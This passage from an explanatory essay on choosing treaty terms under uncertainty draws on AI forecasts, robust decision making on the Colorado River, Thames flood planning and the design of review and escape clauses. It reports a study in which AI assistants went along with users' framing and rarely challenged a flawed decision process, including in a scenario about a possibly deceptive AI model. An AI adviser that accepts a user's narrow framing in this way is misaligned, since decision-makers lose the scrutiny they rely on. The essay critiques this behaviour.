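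The adviser also has to forecast what the treaty would change, and conditional forecasts can mislead here, as in the earlier example of mask rules. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking the AI model Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion. Its estimate was about 62 percent if American legislators paused the training of advanced AI before the end of 2026, and about 8 percent if they did not. The model predicted a pause only after a severe shock, which could itself cause the damage.

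FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, says they are a more reliable guide to a decision's effects when one identifiable person is making the decision, provides the background, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the choice. The company cites a track record for its ordinary forecasts but no test of its causal ones. The missile treaty doesn't meet the first condition because two governments are deciding, and a clause allowing either to reconsider after ten years would make the choice easier to reverse. The ministers should therefore ask for a separate forecast for each version of the treaty they might sign.

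### Whether the adviser questions the decision

A good adviser would also ask whether the ministers are making the decision in the right way. It might ask why they want 30 years instead of 10, or why nobody has invited the most likely third state to the talks.

Forethought's research note *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (April 2026) looked at whether current systems do this. It set out four invented requests for advice and what a good answer to each would include, then compared that with the answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development because the safety team cannot rule out that its latest model is deceptive. The assistants mostly replied with detailed strategic analysis and "rarely challenged the process" or pointed out the biases anyone in that position would have. In another, an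 executive is about to divide computing power among rival teams in a single meeting. The assistants worked through the teams' plans without asking whether one meeting was a sensible way to decide.

They did somewhat better when a senator's aide asked which health bills to support. A couple mentioned, but only in passing, that a politically unrewarding bill on pandemics could do a lot of good.

This evidence is thin. The author spent a couple of days on the exercise, called the conclusions "very tentative", and judged the answers against personal preferences. None of the scenarios involved a treaty, and developers have since released newer models. The ministers can run their own check with little effort by including an obvious flaw when they describe the decision. For example, they might mention that everything they know about the third state comes from one intelligence report, and see whether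 the adviser's answer flags this before any calculations.

An adviser that questions everything would soon become tiresome, so Forethought's draft guidance for AI developers tells the system to question the process mainly when the decision is unusually important and the user seems to be looking at it too narrowly. Otherwise, the system should answer the question.

### Testing a plan against many futures

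The adviser and its critics may never agree on the yearly risk to the cap. *Robust decision making* is a way to choose without that agreement. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, and it grew partly out of an argument there over computer models of war. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations provided insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth.

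Robust decision making starts from a proposed plan, whereas the usual approach is to agree on how likely each future is and then rank the options. Analysts simulate the plan in thousands of different futures and look for the conditions that best distinguish the futures in which it fails. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions and simulate it again. The aim is a plan with low *regret*, the gap between how well it does in a given future and how well the best available plan would have done there. Decision-makers can consider probabilities at the end, by asking how likely the dangerous conditions would have to be to change their choice.

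The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states, and a 1922 compact divides its water between the four states of the Upper Basin and the three of the Lower Basin. From 2010 to 2012, the states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation used a method called robust decision making to study the river up to 2060. They combined possible streamflows, levels of demand and operating rules into 23,508 futures. They found that the Lower Basin was likely to run short if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record.

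The analysts then simulated a manager who added conservation, recycling or desalination whenever reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set thresholds. These adaptive plans balanced the risks better than fixed ones, but the manager still spent too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. In follow-up work, one researcher found that the options in the study would probably not be enough if the chance of a severe decline in flow reached about 30 percent.

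The Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) still uses the method, comparing proposals for the river's next operating rules by how well they perform across a broad range of streamflows and by where they fail. But the states could not agree on who should use less water. The 2007 rules were due to expire at the end of 2026, and the states missed a federal deadline in February to replace them, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026). The Lower Basin had offered some voluntary cuts. The Upper Basin offered no new ones, arguing that it was already living with less snowmelt, according to KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026).

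On 21 August 2026 the federal government imposed a ten-year framework for the Colorado River, with new operating rules every two years. The first rules cut the Lower Basin's normal supply by a sixth, according to the National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*. The Upper Basin faces only voluntary targets. Nevada sued three days later, and Arizona asked to join the case in October. The court expected the government's reply by 10 December, according to Cowboy State Daily's *AG* (2026).

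The study had identified the danger well over a decade earlier and shown which measures would help. But its simulated manager could act for the whole basin, while the real basin has seven state governments that each want the others to bear the burden. A plan for the missile cap would have the same weakness if it assumed that both states would respond to a warning together.

A plan that succeeds in 80 percent of the simulated futures does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of success, because the analysts chose which futures to include. The method also needs a model that turns assumptions into outcomes. Engineers have one for the Colorado's dams, but nobody has an equally dependable one for two rival governments.

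### Deciding in stages

Another approach is to plan the order of later decisions as well as the first one. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) recommends that planners commit to short-term actions now and set up a framework to guide later ones. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, explain that every action may eventually reach an *adaptation tipping point*, where changed conditions prevent it from meeting its objective. Planners draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, showing where they can switch from one action to another, and choose the signals that will trigger a switch.

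A signal has to come early enough for the next action to be ready:

latest decision date = expected tipping point − time needed to prepare the next action.

London's plan for tidal flooding, Thames Estuary 2100, works on this principle. It dates from 2012, a year before the method was published, so it is more a parallel case than a test of the method. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, checks the plan's indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

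The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the plan's first full review brought forward the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The barrier itself, a movable structure that protects London from tidal surges, needs a replacement or upgrade working by 2070. The agency moved the deadline for choosing an option from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. It kept all the options open because their costs and benefits differed less than the original plan had assumed.

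The review worked, because it found that some dates were too late while there were still decades to correct them. But the defences may not be built on time, because the agency owns only 12 percent of the estuary's flood defences, according to an Environment Agency press release, and depends on other owners to do their share.

For the missile cap, suppose it would take four years to negotiate a new treaty that includes a third state, and six years for that state to get from its first engine test to a working missile. If the two states start negotiating when they see the engine test, they will finish two years before the missile works. If they wait for the first working missile, the treaty will come four years too late. If AI shortened the six years to three, they would have to start before the engine test, on an earlier signal such as the purchase of specialised equipment.

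Unlike the Thames, a third state can also change its behaviour to avoid setting off the plan's signal. If it knows the signal is a flight of more than 5,000 kilometres, it can test its missile at 4,900. The two states would do better with several signals and a panel that can reopen the decision when the evidence as a whole weighs against it.

### Review, expiry and escape clauses

Treaties can include such decision points. A *review clause* requires members to meet and consider changes, but the treaty normally continues if they do nothing. An *expiry clause* ends the treaty on a set date unless members renew it. An *escape clause* lets a member exceed a limit in stated circumstances without leaving the treaty.

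The general argument for these clauses is that nobody can foresee the next 30 years, and a firm commitment can lock in a mistake. The clauses may also help persuade states to sign. If Fearon is right that governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer, a chance to renegotiate should help them agree sooner. In his work on leaving treaties, Helfer argues that easy exit encourages more states to join and to make deeper commitments, but also tempts them to leave whenever compliance becomes burdensome.

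Firm commitment has advantages. A state that expects the cap to last will close its spare factories and let its missile designers find other work, which makes a later arms race slower to start. If it expects a review in year 10, it may keep the factories and designers as insurance, and its rival will notice. A review also lets each side threaten to end the cap, and a state that values the cap less can demand concessions in return for continuing it.

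The risk of outright cheating before a review is probably smaller. In the earlier repeated game, a state valued each year at 0.8 of the year before, and the gain from cheating grew by 3 percent a year. Suppose a review in year 20 has a 5 percent chance of ending the cap. Complying until then is worth 14.6 to each state, and cheating just before it is worth 13.0. Complying is better unless the chance of the cap ending exceeds about 25 percent. An end date known for certain would be far worse, as the same game showed.

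The record of actual treaties includes successes and failures for both designs:

- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent.
- The Antarctic Treaty has allowed any of its decision-making members to call a review conference since 1991, and none has done so.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date and a review every five years. The United States, which wanted to build missile defences, gave six months' notice and left in 2002, a few months short of the treaty's thirtieth anniversary.
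- New START's fixed term ran out with nothing to replace it.

Naval treaties have used escape clauses to deal with almost exactly the problem that worries the ministers. The London naval treaty of 1930 let its members exceed their limits if a country outside the treaty built ships that threatened them. Its 1936 successor, which Japan refused to join, had a similar clause. In 1938, when Japan would not say how large its new battleships were, Britain, France and the United States used the clause to raise the maximum size from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The treaty lasted until war broke out the next year, but by then it restrained very little.

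These cases cannot show which clauses make treaties last, because states choose the clauses to suit the situation. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos reported in 2005, from a random sample of agreements, that states choose limited terms more often when they are less sure what an agreement will bring. Treaties with expiry dates might therefore end sooner even if the dates did no harm. The comparison of easily amended constitutions with hard-to-amend ones is better evidence for flexibility, because it allowed for other factors. But unlike a missed renewal, an amendment does not end the arrangement.

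An expiry date can make parties negotiate without making them agree, as it did on the Colorado River. The states that share the river had nearly 20 years' notice that the 2007 rules would end, but it still has rules only because the federal government could impose them. Two sovereign countries have no higher government to do that, so if they miss a renewal deadline, they have no cap.

### What each version of the treaty is worth

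Suppose each year the cap holds is worth 1 to the two states together, a sudden collapse is worth −10, and an orderly lapse, with notice and time to adjust, is worth −2. Later years count as much as earlier ones, and not signing is worth 0.

Should the ministers sign at all? If the hazard rate is *h*, each year offers a gain of 1 with probability 1 − *h* and a loss of 10 with probability *h*. Signing is worthwhile as long as

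1 − h > 10 × h,

which means a hazard below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent a year. At that rate, the cap would have only a 6 percent chance of lasting 30 years. With these values, the long dispute between the adviser's 70 percent and the ministers' 49 does not affect whether to sign, because both figures are far above 6.

The difference between the two forecasts would matter if a collapse were much worse. At a cost of 50, signing is worthwhile only if the yearly hazard is below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. The adviser's 70 percent implies a yearly hazard of 1.2 percent and the ministers' 49 percent implies 2.3, so the adviser would sign and the ministers would refuse. The ministers should therefore work out roughly what a collapse would cost before they spend more effort on the forecast.

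If a collapse reduces the treaty's value by 10, the remaining choice is between versions of the treaty. A fixed 30-year treaty with a 2 percent chance of collapse each year is expected to stay in force for 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98³⁰ = 22.27 years, and its chance of collapsing before the term ends is 45.45 percent. Its net value is therefore 22.27 − 10 × 0.4545, or about 17.7.

Reviews at years 10 and 20 would each add a 5 percent chance that the treaty lapses. If the reviews catch problems early and cut the hazard to 1.5 percent, the cap has an 86 percent chance of reaching the first review, an 82 percent chance of continuing past it, and a 67 percent chance of starting the third decade. Adding up the years and subtracting the expected losses gives 19.2. If the reviews instead weaken commitment and raise the hazard to 2.5 percent, the result is 14.7.

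| Version of the treaty | Yearly hazard | Expected years in force | Chance of collapse | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for 30 years | 2% | 22.3 | 45% | 17.7 |
| Reviews that catch problems | 1.5% | 22.9 | 35% | 19.2 |
| Reviews that change nothing | 2% | 21.3 | 44% | 16.8 |
| Reviews that weaken commitment | 2.5% | 19.9 | 51% | 14.7 |
| Fixed, with an escape clause | 2% | 22.3 | 23% | 19.5 |

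Reviews are worthwhile only if they bring the hazard down to about 1.8 percent or less. The possible loss from including them is about 3, twice the possible gain of 1.5, so a minister who wanted to keep regret low would choose the fixed term. A minister willing to use probabilities would need to be at least 67 percent sure that reviews would cut the hazard to 1.5 percent rather than raise it to 2.5. The treaty record does not justify that much confidence.

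Much of the problem comes from what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the treaty continues by default, so that a review cannot end it, the required confidence falls from 67 to 47 percent. If the treaty expires by default and each renewal has a 20 percent chance of failing, it is worth only 16.3 even with the lower hazard, less than the fixed term with no reviews.

The table's last row assumes that half of all failures would come from a third state, and that an escape clause would turn each of those collapses into an orderly lapse. States might abuse the clause and leave more often, but if half the failures were still orderly, the treaty would be worth more than the plain fixed term until the yearly hazard reached almost 2.5 percent. On these numbers, the best choice is a 30-year treaty with an escape clause tied to a third state's missiles. Regular reviews are a reasonable addition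 if the cap continues whenever the two sides fail to agree.
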